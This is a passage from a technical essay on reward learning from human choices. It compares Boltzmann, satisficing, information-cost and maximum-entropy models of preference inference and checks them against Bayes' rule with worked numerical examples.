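Jeon and colleagues prove that, for a given reward function and choice set, fixing the average shortfall is the same as fixing β. This is narrower than their conclusion that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality "are in fact equivalent". Simon's satisficer, as they describe it, picks an option above a threshold and doesn't have to meet an average. If the threshold is 0.8 and the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, only the best option is acceptable, and a satisficer who knows the rewards takes it every time. A Boltzmann chooser who averages 0.8 takes it 68 per cent of the time. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) note in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* that satisficing is the same as optimising whenever the threshold lies between the best option and the second best.

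Maximum entropy works just as well with a threshold as its constraint. If the only known fact is that the person always gets at least 0.5, the maximum-entropy distribution gives each of the two acceptable options probability 0.5 and the third option 0. If the person gets at least 0.5 nine times in ten, the constraint is on the average of a quantity that equals 1 for acceptable options and 0 for the others. The solution is exponential in that quantity, so all acceptable options are equally probable, and the probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. All three models have maximum entropy under their own constraints, so maximum entropy is no reason to prefer the Boltzmann rule to the other two.

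They draw different conclusions from the same choice of X:

| What the analyst holds fixed | X is best | X is in the middle | X is worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward of 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Reward always at least 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reward at least 0.5 nine times in ten | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The differences grow with more data. If the person picks X ten times running, the Boltzmann model puts the odds of "X is best" against "X is in the middle" at about 40,000 to 1. Both threshold models leave the odds even, however long the run, because they make all acceptable options equally likely to be chosen. Under the strict threshold, however, a single careless choice of an unacceptable option permanently rules out the true reward function. The nine-in-ten version only makes it 4.5 times less probable relative to a reward function under which that option is acceptable.

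A real satisficer's ten choices may not be ten independent observations. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) gives the standard definition, in which a person explores until some action exceeds the aspiration level, then keeps choosing that action. If the first action exceeds it, the other nine choices only repeat the first, and an analyst who multiplies ten probabilities together counts the same evidence ten times.

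Past experience also matters in the model that Shinriki and colleagues study, where a person values each option by its share of past trials multiplied by the difference between its average reward and the aspiration level. Suppose one option has averaged 0.6 over eight trials and another 0.4 over two. With an aspiration level of 0.5, the values are 0.08 and −0.02, and the person stays with the first option. With an aspiration level of 0.8, they are −0.16 and −0.08, so the person tries the second, despite its lower average. An analyst using a Boltzmann model would take this as evidence that the person likes the second option more, but the person chose it because both options had fallen short of the aspiration level and the second had been tried less often.

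The distinction also affects systems that learn from demonstrations. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) defines a demonstration as acceptable when its cost is below the demonstrator's aspiration level. For example, a novice at a lunar-lander game may accept any landing without a crash, even a slow and jerky one. The paper notes that a learner that matches the demonstrator's average reward reaches the aspiration level only on average. Its method instead trains a policy to do at least as well as the demonstrations on every cost feature. This guarantees an acceptable result without estimating the reward, provided that more of any feature never lowers the cost. But the method doesn't estimate how much of one feature the person would give up for another, which is usually the reason for inferring a reward distribution.

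The Boltzmann rule is one model of choosing well enough. In this model, a person is more likely to choose the better option when the reward gap is larger, so an analyst can infer the sizes of gaps from choice frequencies. Whether people choose this way is an empirical question.

### At most ε

In ordinary speech, a person who chooses well enough loses *at most* a certain amount. The corresponding constraint is an inequality,

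Σ P(c) r(c) ≥ max r − ε.

If choosing uniformly at random already satisfies the bound, the uniform distribution has the highest entropy and β = 0. Otherwise the person's average lies exactly on the bound, and β is the same as under the equality. In the example with rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, the two versions agree up to ε = 0.5. For larger ε, β stays at zero under the inequality but becomes negative under the equality.

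Negative values seem far-fetched until one remembers that the analyst does not know the rewards. Suppose that a person chooses between A and B, whose rewards differ by d. If the person picks the worse option with probability e, the expected shortfall is e × d, so

e = ε/d and β = ln(d/ε − 1) / d.

Let ε = 0.1, and let the person choose A nine times in ten. This fits exactly with a reward function in which A is better by 1 and with one in which B is better by 0.111, because losing 1 once in ten choices and losing 0.111 nine times in ten both average 0.1. The equality version gives both reward functions the same likelihood, and more choices at the same rate would never distinguish them. Under the inequality version, a person for whom B is better by 0.111 chooses at random. Ten choices, nine of them A, then make the reward function that favours A about 40 times as probable as the other.

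The ambiguity is an instance of a general problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's result that behaviour cannot rule out the hypothesis that people act *against* their own preferences, even if one favours simpler explanations. An analyst has to exclude that hypothesis by assumption. The inequality excludes it because it never makes β negative, whereas the equality can.

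Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use the upper bound without any choice model. They take a declared bound on each demonstrator's shortfall and keep every reward function under which all demonstrators stay within their bounds. They don't assign probabilities to the reward functions in this set. The set can include a reward function under which all behaviour is equally good, so they need further rules to pick a useful one.

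They also construct a case in which a maximum-entropy estimate goes badly wrong even though every declared bound is valid. There are two actions, whose non-negative rewards add up to 1. A careful demonstrator takes the better action 90 per cent of the time, with a bound of 0.1. Several careless ones always take the worse action, with a bound of 1, which any behaviour would satisfy. The analyst converts each bound into a fixed β before fitting the rewards. If the careful demonstrator gets β = 4 and the careless ones get 0.5, fifteen careless demonstrators are enough to make the worse action appear better by at least 0.5. If the analyst uses only the bounds, the worse action can appear better by at most 0.11.

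The error comes from converting an uninformative bound into a positive β. Choosing at random also satisfies a bound of 1, so the inequality version of the satisficing problem would give the careless demonstrators β = 0, and their choices would not affect the estimate. The case is therefore stronger evidence against a fixed conversion from ε to β than against maximum entropy itself.

### Fixing ε is not fixing β

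The correspondence between ε and β holds for one reward function at a time. In Bayes' rule, Jeon and colleagues use the same β for every candidate reward function, but their derivation starts from a fixed ε, which requires a different β for each. For two options, with ε = 0.1 and with β = 2.20, the assumptions agree only when the gap is 1:

| Reward gap | Error rate if ε = 0.1 | β that this requires | Error rate if β = 2.20 |
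|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2.77 | 25% |
| 1 | 10% | 2.20 | 10% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.47 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 2% | 0.78 | 1 in 59,000 |

The probability of a mistake falls in inverse proportion to its size if ε is fixed, and exponentially if β is fixed. An analyst who sees a person choose A over B 99 times in 100 therefore infers a reward gap of 10 with ε fixed, but only 2.09 with β fixed. A single surprising choice is strong evidence against a large gap if β is fixed, but only moderate evidence if ε is fixed.

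The thirty judgements of answers A, B and C illustrate the effect on a reward distribution. With β = 1, the candidates with gaps of 0, 0.5 and 1 between neighbouring answers had posterior probabilities of 0.07, 0.66 and 0.26. If instead the person is assumed to lose at most 0.2 on average in each comparison, the probabilities are 0.15, 0.48 and 0.38. If the person is assumed to lose *exactly* 0.2, the probabilities are 0, 0.56 and 0.44. The candidate without gaps has probability zero even before the first judgement, because nobody can lose 0.2 by choosing between equally good answers. In general, an exact shortfall eliminates every reward function whose options differ by less than ε.

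### Whether the shortfall is information

Jaynes required a constraint to be testable, meaning that one can check whether a given probability distribution satisfies it. A constraint on expected shortfall meets this requirement when the reward function is known, because anyone can calculate the shortfall from a set of choice probabilities. In reward learning the function is unknown, so the same expected shortfall has to apply to every candidate function. Setting it to 0.1 assumes that the person loses 0.1 on average whatever they want, which is a strong claim that a record of choices could not establish.

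Choices also do not fix the scale of the rewards, so a shortfall of 0.1 means nothing until a scale is set. Kim and colleagues set it by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1, and they warn that other scales need different values of ε. One could instead state the shortfall as a share of the gap between two options, for example a tenth. This avoids units, but it implies an error rate of 10 per cent however large the gap is, so one could infer from choices which option is better but not how much better.

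Sometimes ε can be based on a measurement. Researchers might measure how much money people forgo in a game with known payoffs, and assume that they are about as careful in a similar game where their aims are unknown. That assumption would be open to criticism. Judgements of written answers have no known payoffs to measure against, so there ε is a modelling decision, just as β is. Deriving the model from satisficing only replaces the choice of β with a choice of ε. Researchers can also estimate β from data, but this requires further assumptions.

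### Paying for thought

Another explanation for imperfect choices is that choosing well takes effort. Jeon and colleagues mention a derivation based on this idea but call it more complex than they need. The derivation does give a reason for using the same β with different reward functions.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe a person who starts with default choice probabilities p₀ and pays to change them. They assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on probability, adds up over successive steps and is higher for less probable outcomes. Only a logarithmic cost satisfies all three conditions. The person then maximises expected reward minus the average cost,

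Σ p(c) r(c) − (1/β) Σ p(c) ln(p(c) / p₀(c)),

and the solution is p(c) ∝ p₀(c) exp(β r(c)). The second sum is the relative entropy of the choices from the defaults, and 1/β is the price of one unit of it. If the defaults are uniform, this is the Boltzmann rule. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes that case as the best policy for an agent that starts out indifferent and has limited energy for investigating its options.

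With rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, uniform defaults and β = 2.12, the person's average reward is 0.80, or 0.66 after an information penalty of 0.14. Choosing at random has no penalty and yields 0.50. Always choosing the best option has a penalty of 0.52 and yields 0.48, slightly less than choosing at random. The probabilities that maximise entropy at an average reward of 0.80 also maximise average reward at an information penalty of 0.14, and Ortega and Braun note both readings. An analyst estimating a person's behaviour uses the first reading, while a person deciding how hard to think uses the second.

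The reward gap inferred from a person's choices depends on the defaults. Suppose a person picks A over B 90 per cent of the time but would pick A 80 per cent of the time without thinking, perhaps because it is always listed first. The reward gap is then 0.81 in units of 1/β. An analyst who ignored the habit and assumed equal defaults would overstate the gap as 2.20.

Ortega and Braun also try to connect their formula with Simon's work. If a person with limited resources had to include those limits in the optimisation, the problem would be harder than the original one. To avoid this regress, they suppose that the person draws options at random, keeps the best so far and stops when resources run out. An observer can still describe the choices with probabilities, and the number of draws corresponds to β. For rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, three draws give probabilities of 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04, which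 is much like a Boltzmann distribution.

But the resemblance is limited. If the middle reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the searcher's probabilities do not change, because they depend only on the order of the options, but at β = 2.12 the Boltzmann probability of the best option drops from 0.68 to 0.52. An analyst can therefore learn little more than a ranking from the searcher's choices. Ortega and Braun prove that the difference between the two distributions shrinks exponentially as the number of draws grows. By then, however, both people choose the best option almost every time, so they make few of the mistakes an analyst needs to learn the sizes of the gaps between rewards.

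Rational inattention, a theory from economics, starts from a person who doesn't yet know how good the options are. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, let the person collect any information at all about the payoffs, at a cost of λ per unit of expected reduction in entropy. This is roughly a fixed price for each yes-or-no question. The person then takes the option with the highest expected payoff. The best strategy leads to choice probabilities of

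P(c) = P₀(c) exp(r(c)/λ) / Σ P₀(c′) exp(r(c′)/λ),

so 1/λ plays the part of β. P₀(c) is the overall probability of choosing c, averaged over everything that the person thought possible beforehand. It follows from the person's prior beliefs and from λ, whereas Ortega and Braun's defaults are an input. When the person has no reason to distinguish the options in advance, all the P₀(c) are equal and the plain Boltzmann rule results.

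When the person does have a reason, the plain rule can be misleading. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 with probability one quarter and 0 otherwise. If each unit of information takes more than about 0.46 off the reward, which corresponds to a β below 2.20, asking questions is not worthwhile, and the person takes the safe option every time, even when the other would have given 1. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 2 would pick the better option on 73 per cent of those occasions. An analyst who knew the options and saw only safe choices would conclude that the person valued the safe option more, when the person had expected too little from the other to investigate it.

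In Matějka and McKay's theory, β should stay the same from one decision to the next if the price of information does. Raising the stakes then makes the person ask more questions and make fewer mistakes, as in the last column of the table of error rates. Matějka and McKay contrast this with an earlier version of the theory, in which the person has a fixed *capacity* for information and cannot take in more when more is at stake. Someone with fixed capacity who knows the size of the gap but not which option is better makes mistakes at the same rate for every gap. β is then inversely proportional to the gap, and the size of the gap cannot be inferred from the frequency of mistakes. A constant price of information is therefore a better foundation for the usual Bayesian calculation than a constant shortfall, but it is a substantive assumption about people. Ortega and Braun themselves expect that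 β may change with the choice set.

Costs of this kind explain why people make more mistakes when less is at stake, but many human mistakes are systematic. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists framing effects, loss aversion, anchoring and misjudged probabilities, none of which looks like random error around the best option. Under the Boltzmann rule, a person who pursues a good aim with a bad plan looks like someone who wanted the bad result or was hardly trying. The paper recommends modelling the limits on a person's time and memory directly, so that an analyst can recognise a failed plan as an attempt at a different result.

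## Choosing the distribution over rewards directly

Every model of how a person chooses includes an assumption about the person's mistakes, such as a fixed β or a fixed shortfall. An analyst can avoid using such a model by putting constraints on the rewards directly. Maximum entropy then gives a reward distribution in a single step, without a choice rule or Bayes' rule. But the data are choices, so the analyst first has to translate "the person preferred A to B" into a constraint on the distribution, and different translations lead to quite different results.

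### When only the ranking is known

*Maximum Entropy Utility* (Abbas, 2006) begins with a person who has only ranked K outcomes from worst to best. The ranking is enough to choose between sure outcomes, but choosing between a sure outcome and a gamble also depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value. Abbas therefore needs a *utility function*, a reward function that ranks gambles by their average reward. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, so the worst outcome can have utility 0 and the best utility 1.

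The K − 1 steps between neighbouring outcomes remain unknown. No step is negative and together they add up to 1, and every set of steps with these two properties fits the ranking. Abbas argues that the ranking gives no reason to favour one set over another, and spreads probability uniformly over all of them. Relative to a uniform reference distribution, this is the maximum-entropy reward distribution. The size x of each step then has the density

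(K − 2)(1 − x)^(K−3), for x between 0 and 1,

and its mean is 1/(K − 1).

With five outcomes there are four steps, each with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.19. Each step has a 1/8 probability of exceeding one half, and no two steps can do so at once, so in half of the admissible utility functions one step is larger than the other three combined. The average function has four equal steps, and few of the admissible functions resemble it.

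Abbas nevertheless treats the average utility function as the person's own. This doesn't affect a single choice between gambles, because averaging over utility functions first or over outcomes first gives the same number. But the average doesn't show how much the analyst could gain by asking another question. For example, the middle outcome and an even gamble between the best and the worst both have an average utility of 0.5, but the absolute difference between their utilities averages 0.19 across the admissible functions.

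### Entropy of a single utility function

Abbas's second method, which is easy to confuse with the first, selects one utility function instead of a distribution over many. The steps of a utility function are non-negative and add up to 1, like probabilities, so one can calculate their entropy, −Σ Δuᵢ ln Δuᵢ, where Δuᵢ is the size of step i. Abbas proposes choosing the utility function whose steps have the highest entropy, subject to whatever else is known about the person. If only the ranking is known, all the steps are equal, as they are on average under the first method.

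For amounts of money, the same calculation gives a straight line, which is the utility function of someone indifferent to risk. If the person has stated some utilities, the solution joins those points with straight lines. In one of Abbas's examples, a party host has stated utilities for six outcomes worth between $0 and $100, including 0.67 for $50 and 0.95 for $90. The method gives $70 a utility of 0.81. The smooth risk-averse curve behind the host's answers gives about 0.83, so the error is small with this many points. Each observed choice between gambles adds an inequality, which requires the chosen gamble's average utility to be at least as high as the rejected one's.

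However, the steps are differences in utility, not probabilities. Their entropy measures how evenly spaced a person's utilities are, whereas Jaynes's principle describes what an analyst doesn't know. Abbas argues for even steps on the grounds that unequal ones would add information that the ranking doesn't contain. That is plausible when only the ranking is known, but the two methods give different results once the person makes a choice. Suppose the person prefers the middle of three outcomes to a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best and a 30 per cent chance of the worst. The middle utility must then be at least 0.7. The uniform distribution shrinks to the interval from 0.7 to 1, with an average of 0.85. The most even pair of steps is 0.7 and 0.3, which implies that the person is indifferent between the middle outcome and the gamble, despite their stated preference.

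*Some Notes on Maximum Entropy Utility* (2019) makes a similar objection with a different constraint. Suppose there are three steps and the person says that each is at least as large as the one before. The admissible steps form a triangle with corners (0, 0, 1), (0, ½, ½) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Equal steps satisfy the constraint, so the highest-entropy solution is still (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), as if the person had said nothing. The paper instead recommends the average of the corners, (0.11, 0.28, 0.61), which is the centre of the triangle. This is also the mean of a uniform distribution over the triangle, so Abbas's first method gives the answer the paper recommends. The objection therefore applies to maximising the entropy of a single utility function, but not to that method.

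The second case has six outcomes and a gamble that gives each of the best five with equal probability. The person says this gamble is worth the same as one that gives the best outcome with some probability between 0.6 and 0.7, and the worst outcome otherwise. If the values of the outcomes rise in equal steps from 0 to 1, the first gamble is worth exactly 0.6, which the interval includes, so the method returns equal steps. It would also return equal steps if the interval were 0.5 to 0.6.

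Inequalities cause the problem in both cases. If the maximum-entropy solution already satisfies an inequality, adding that inequality as a constraint doesn't change the solution, as with an upper bound on a person's shortfall. The same thing happens below, where each preference is an inequality about a reward distribution.

### Three ways to write down a preference

Let g be the reward gap r(A) − r(B), and suppose it can only be −1, 0 or +1. The reference distribution gives each value a probability of one third. The person then prefers A. An analyst could take this to mean that A is certainly better, that A is better with probability 0.9, or that A is better by 0.5 on average.

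| Constraint | g = −1 | g = 0 | g = +1 | Average gap | Relative entropy from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| A is certainly better | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| A is better with probability 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| The average gap is 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The first of these is a *hard constraint*. It removes every reward function that disagrees with the feedback and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, analyse a robot that learns this way. A reward function is a point on a sphere of possible feature weights, and each comparison cuts the sphere with a plane through its centre. The belief stays uniform over the region that satisfies all the comparisons so far. They measure progress in bits,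 with one bit for each halving of that region, and the total equals the relative entropy from the uniform reference in bits. A robot that chooses its own questions gains at most one bit per answer on average, because it can't know which side of the cut the answer will rule out. A teacher who knows the right reward can choose a comparison that removes three quarters of the remaining region, gaining two bits.

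Hard constraints require a person who never makes a mistake. In the thirty judgements of answers A, B and C, each answer beat each of the others at least twice. If every judgement is a hard constraint that allows ties, the only reward functions left are those that rate all three answers equally. If ties are excluded, no reward function is left. The analysis removes reward functions that violate a comparison, but the robot's working algorithm only lowers their weight.

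A hard constraint can also set a minimum margin. Kim and colleagues, whose method keeps a set of reward functions without placing a distribution over it, consider an analyst who knows that one demonstrator outperforms another by at least a given amount. These margins add up along a chain of comparisons, so if the first demonstrator beats the second by at least 1 and the second beats the third by at least 1, the best and worst behaviour differ by at least 2 under every remaining reward function. Any positive margin therefore excludes the useless reward function under which all behaviour is equally good.

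The second reading is a *probability constraint*. It fixes the total weight on "A is better" and again preserves proportions, both inside that group and outside it. Philosophers call this Jeffrey conditioning. *Updating Probabilities* explains that Jeffrey conditioning is a special case of minimising relative entropy, and that ordinary conditioning on a certain fact is a special case of Jeffrey conditioning. The 0.9 is the analyst's confidence after hearing the answer, which may differ from what Bayes' rule would give for a person who errs one time in ten.

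The third reading, an *expected-margin constraint*, fixes the average gap. Its solution multiplies the reference probability by exp(λg), with λ = 0.834, so each extra unit of gap makes a hypothesis 2.30 times as probable relative to the reference. Unlike the other two constraints, it can change the relative probabilities of hypotheses that agree on which option is better. If A's lead could be 1 or 2, a probability constraint would leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, but a binding expected-margin constraint would shift probability towards 2.

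Because the average gap is sensitive to size, a preference for A can fail to raise the probability that A is better. Suppose the gap is initially either −1 or +10 with equal probability, so its average is 4.5. If a preference for A requires the average to be *at least* 0.5, nothing changes, and the probability that B is better stays at one half. If it requires the average to be *exactly* 0.5, the probability that A is better falls to 0.14, even though the person said they prefer A. Expected margins make sense only when the reference distribution doesn't already contain gaps much larger than the margin.

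### The general solution

The standard method for expected margins comes from classification. In *Maximum entropy discrimination*, Jaakkola, Meila and Jebara (1999) sorted examples into two classes by the sign of a score, and looked for a distribution over scoring functions instead of the single best one. Preference feedback has the same form if we treat each comparison as an example and the reward gap as its score.

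Number the comparisons t = 1, …, T, and write gₜ(r) for the reward of the winner minus the reward of the loser under reward function r. Let m(r) be the reference distribution. The problem is to find the p(r) that minimises the relative entropy D(p‖m), subject to an average gap of at least γₜ in each comparison:

∫ p(r) gₜ(r) dr ≥ γₜ.

The method of Lagrange multipliers, applied as it was to the die but with D(p‖m) in place of the entropy and one multiplier λₜ for each comparison, gives

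p(r) = m(r) exp(Σ λₜ (gₜ(r) − γₜ)) / Z(λ).

This is the reference distribution times an exponential in the reward gaps. The margins γₜ cancel between the numerator and Z, but keeping them makes the next step simpler. Since the constraints are inequalities, no multiplier is negative, and a multiplier is positive only if its comparison meets the required margin exactly.

The exponent is a weighted sum of the options' rewards. Each option's weight is the sum of the multipliers for the comparisons it won minus the sum for those it lost. An option the person never compared has weight zero, so if its reward is independent of the others in the reference distribution, the feedback leaves that reward's distribution unchanged.

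A constraint on the expected margin makes A better than B on average, but doesn't require r(A) to exceed r(B). If the two rewards are independent under the reference distribution, they are also independent under the solution, because the exponential of a sum is a product. For example, if both rewards start out normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and A is preferred with an expected margin of 1, the solution moves the means to 0.5 and −0.5. If the analyst later learns that r(B) is 1, the expected value of r(A) stays at 0.5, so B now looks better than A despite the recorded preference. Under a hard constraint that r(A) exceed r(B), r(A) would have to be above 1, and its expected value would rise to 1.53.

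### Solving for the multipliers

The unknown p(r) may cover infinitely many reward functions, but there is only one multiplier per comparison. The *dual problem* uses this. It replaces the search over distributions with a search over multipliers, and asks for the λ ≥ 0 that maximises

J(λ) = −ln Z(λ), where Z(λ) = ∫ m(r) exp(Σ λₜ (gₜ(r) − γₜ)) dr.

The derivative of J with respect to λₜ is γₜ minus the current average gap. If the average gap is smaller than the margin γₜ, the derivative is positive and λₜ should increase. If the gap is larger than the margin, λₜ should decrease, but not below zero. Because J is concave, any local maximum is also a global maximum. The maximum value of J equals the smallest attainable relative entropy.

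For the three hypotheses with an average gap of 0.5,

J(λ) = 0.5λ − ln((exp(−λ) + 1 + exp(λ)) / 3).

Newton's method divides the slope by the variance of the gap to get the next step. At λ = 0 the slope is 0.5 and the variance is 0.667, so the first step moves λ to 0.75. The average gap there is 0.458, which is still too small. The next two steps move λ to 0.832 and then 0.834. At 0.834 the average gap is 0.500 and J is 0.197, which is the relative entropy in the last row of the table.

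Jaakkola and colleagues point out that the method is practical only if one can calculate Z. If the list of candidate reward functions is finite, Z is a sum. Otherwise it is an integral, which has a closed form for some combinations of reward function and reference distribution. For other combinations, the analyst has to approximate it.

Many multipliers are usually zero. If A must beat B by at least 1 on average and B must beat C by at least 1, then the average gap between A and C is at least 2, so a third comparison in which A beats C with a margin of 1 has no effect on the distribution. Repeating A's win over B with the same margin also has no effect. Jaakkola and colleagues regard this sparseness as an advantage. It is one for classification, because the expected share of non-zero multipliers puts an upper bound on the error rate on new examples. It is questionable for learning about a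 person, because ten separate judgements in favour of A would ordinarily be stronger evidence than one, but ten identical expected-margin constraints have the same effect as one.

### Feedback that contradicts itself

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no distribution can satisfy all three comparisons with positive margins. The three reward differences sum to zero under every reward function, so their averages do too. The same problem arises if the person chose A over B once and B over A another time. Fitting real feedback therefore requires *slack*, which allows the distribution to miss a margin with a penalty.

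Zhu and Xing (2009), in *Maximum Entropy Discrimination Markov Networks*, add an amount of slack to each constraint and charge C for each unit. *Max-Margin Nonparametric Latent Feature Models for Link Prediction* (2016) writes the whole problem in one line. In terms of rewards, with the same margin γ for all comparisons, it is to minimise

D(p‖m) + C Σ max(0, γ − average of gₜ under p).

The solution keeps its exponential form, and the only change to the dual problem is that no multiplier may exceed C. This limits the effect of a single mistaken judgement on the distribution. Repeated judgements can have a larger effect, because the multipliers for ten identical comparisons can add up to 10C.

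Jaakkola and colleagues had instead treated each margin as uncertain too, giving it a prior distribution of its own and minimising the relative entropy of rewards and margins together. Their main choice of prior has the density c exp(−c(1 − γₜ)) for margins up to 1. A comparison has no penalty if its average margin is at least 1 − 1/c. With c = 5, that threshold is 0.8, and the penalty is 0.58 for an average margin of 0.5, 2.39 for 0 and 6.70 for −1. Because the prior gives negative margins some probability, a solution always exists. *Feature Selection and Dualities in Maximum Entropy Discrimination* (2013) presents this as a more principled way to choose a penalty, since the penalty follows from a stated prior. However, the analyst still has to choose c, and a record of choices is no more help in setting c than in setting C.

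Both versions penalize the *average* gap, so a distribution in which A is slightly worse with high probability and far better with low probability may incur no penalty.

### A normal reference keeps its spread

Suppose that rewards are linear, so that r(option) = w · f(option) for a list of features f and unknown weights w, and that the reference distribution makes the weights independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Write η for the sum of λₜ times the difference in features between winner and loser. The solution is proportional to

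exp(−½ |w|²) exp(η · w), which is proportional to exp(−½ |w − η|²).

This is another normal distribution with the same variance as before, so the feedback changes only the mean, which is now η. Zhu and Xing prove this result for a general class of prediction problems. They also show that η is exactly the solution of the corresponding max-margin method, a relative of the support vector machine that finds a single best set of weights. If the analyst uses only average rewards to predict which option the person will prefer, the learned distribution therefore gives the same predictions as those weights.

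The thirty judgements illustrate what a fixed width means. Let the three rewards be independent and normal with variance 1, and let each judgement have a margin of 1, with a penalty of C per unit of shortfall.

| Cost C | Average rewards of A, B and C | Probability that A is better than C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.16, 0, −0.16 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 or more | 1, 0, −1 | 0.92 |

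Collecting a hundred times as many judgements in the same proportions would have the same effect as making the penalty a hundred times as high. The probability that A is better than C therefore never rises above 0.92, however many judgements the person makes. That ceiling depends on the margin and on the variance of the reference distribution, both of which the analyst chose before seeing any feedback. The spread of this reward distribution therefore doesn't measure how much the analyst has learned.

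Other reference distributions do change their width, though not always in the expected direction. Zhu and Xing also study the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than the normal. If its variance starts at 0.5, the average weight becomes 0.27 at η = 0.5, 0.67 at η = 1 and 1.71 at η = 1.5. Weak evidence has less effect than it would with the normal reference and strong evidence has more, which helps to suppress irrelevant features. The variance also increases, from 0.5 to 1.11 at η = 1, so feedback makes the analyst less certain of the weight.

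Maximum entropy discrimination has a good record as a classifier. Jaakkola and colleagues tested it on 169 breast-cancer cases, using a normal distribution with adjustable variances for each class. It made 8 errors, compared with 16 for the same model fitted by maximum likelihood and 10 for a linear support vector machine. But such tests check only the sign of an average score, so the results would be the same if the distribution around that average were much too wide or much too narrow.

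### Beliefs over reward hypotheses in a reasoning model

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) solves a problem of the same form inside a language model. A *process reward model* scores each step of a worked solution by the chance that continuing from there leads to a correct answer. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several attempts. The scores tend to be too high, partly because the training examples may come from a stronger model than the one attempting the problems.

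The method attaches 20 small networks to one shared model, and each of them is a separate hypothesis about the reward. For every step of a solution it calculates a probability distribution α over the 20 hypotheses, in two stages. The first stage favours hypotheses that explain the data. If ℓₘ is the log-likelihood of the observed successes under hypothesis m, it maximises

Σ αₘ ℓₘ − τ₁ D(α‖uniform),

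and the solution is αₘ ∝ exp(ℓₘ/τ₁). With new problems there are no observed successes, so a further network learns to predict this distribution from the text. The second stage takes the result, α′, as its reference distribution and favours hypotheses with low rewards. It minimises

Σ αₘ rₘ + τ₂ D(α‖α′),

with the solution αₘ ∝ α′ₘ exp(−rₘ/τ₂). This is the exponential form of an expected-value constraint, except that Qiao and colleagues set the multiplier, 1/τ₂, instead of a target for the average. The final score is the average reward under α.

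Both constants are 0.05, so both stages weight some hypotheses far more heavily than others. The first stage would be Bayes' rule at τ₁ = 1, but τ₁ = 0.05 raises each likelihood to the twentieth power. If 8 of 16 continuations succeed, Bayes' rule favours a predicted success rate of 0.5 over one of 0.6 by 1.4 to 1, while the method's target distribution favours it by nearly 700 to 1. In the second stage, two equally reliable hypotheses with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 produce a score of 0.601, almost equal to the lower reward. The method is therefore closer to selecting cautiously among hypotheses than to describing the range of hypotheses the data leave open.

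On four benchmarks of questions with images, the new reward model predicted success rates more accurately than a standard process reward model, with an average mean squared error of 0.173 compared with 0.209. When only overestimates were counted, the errors were 0.148 and 0.195. The practical gain was smaller. An 8-billion-parameter model answered 51.8 per cent of the questions correctly with one attempt each. Using the standard reward model to choose the best of 16 attempts raised this to 55.0 per cent, and using the new one raised it to 56.5 per cent. A majority vote among the attempts reached 54.3 per cent. Leaving out the first stage lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on average, and leaving out the second lowered it by 0.8. When a different model generated the answers, the new reward model's advantage over the standard one was 0.8 points.

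The training data were counts of successful continuations, which a computer can identify by checking the mathematical answers, without human preference data. The experiments came closest to human judgement with a benchmark in which people had marked 26,950 reasoning steps for correctness. On this benchmark, the method's overall F1 score, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, was 62.2, compared with 59.8 for the standard model. The results support the calculation as a way to combine reward hypotheses, but they do not test any of the three ways of turning a preference into a constraint, because people were judging correctness, not expressing preferences.

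## Checking the result against Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the usual standard for learning from data, though unlike an expected-margin constraint, it needs a model of the person's mistakes. The two methods give exactly the same result in some cases, but in others only one of them treats ten answers as better evidence than one.

In the earlier example, the gap g between r(A) and r(B) is −1, 0 or +1, with a reference probability of one third each. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the person picks A with probability 0.27, 0.50 or 0.73. After one answer for A, Bayes' rule gives the three gaps probabilities of 0.18, 0.33 and 0.49. Maximum-entropy inference with an expected margin of 0.5 gives them 0.12, 0.27 and 0.62.

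### Bayes' rule as a minimisation

Let ℓ(r) = −ln P(record | r), which is large when reward function r makes the record improbable. Now look for the distribution p that minimises

D(p‖m) + Σ p(r) ℓ(r).

The first term is the cost of departing from the reference distribution m, and the second is the cost of believing in reward functions that explain the record badly. Both are averages of logarithms under p, so they combine into one:

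Σ p(r) ln[p(r) / (m(r) P(record | r))] = D(p‖p\*) − ln P(record),

where p\*(r) = m(r) P(record | r) / P(record). This p\* is the Bayesian posterior. Only the relative entropy D(p‖p\*) depends on p, and it is zero when p = p\* and positive otherwise, so the posterior is the unique minimum. For one answer in favour of A, the costs are as follows.

| Distribution over g | Relative entropy | Average of ℓ | Total |
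|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.773 | 0.773 |
| Expected margin of 0.5 | 0.197 | 0.531 | 0.728 |
| Certainty that g = +1 | 1.099 | 0.313 | 1.412 |
| Bayesian posterior | 0.074 | 0.619 | 0.693 |

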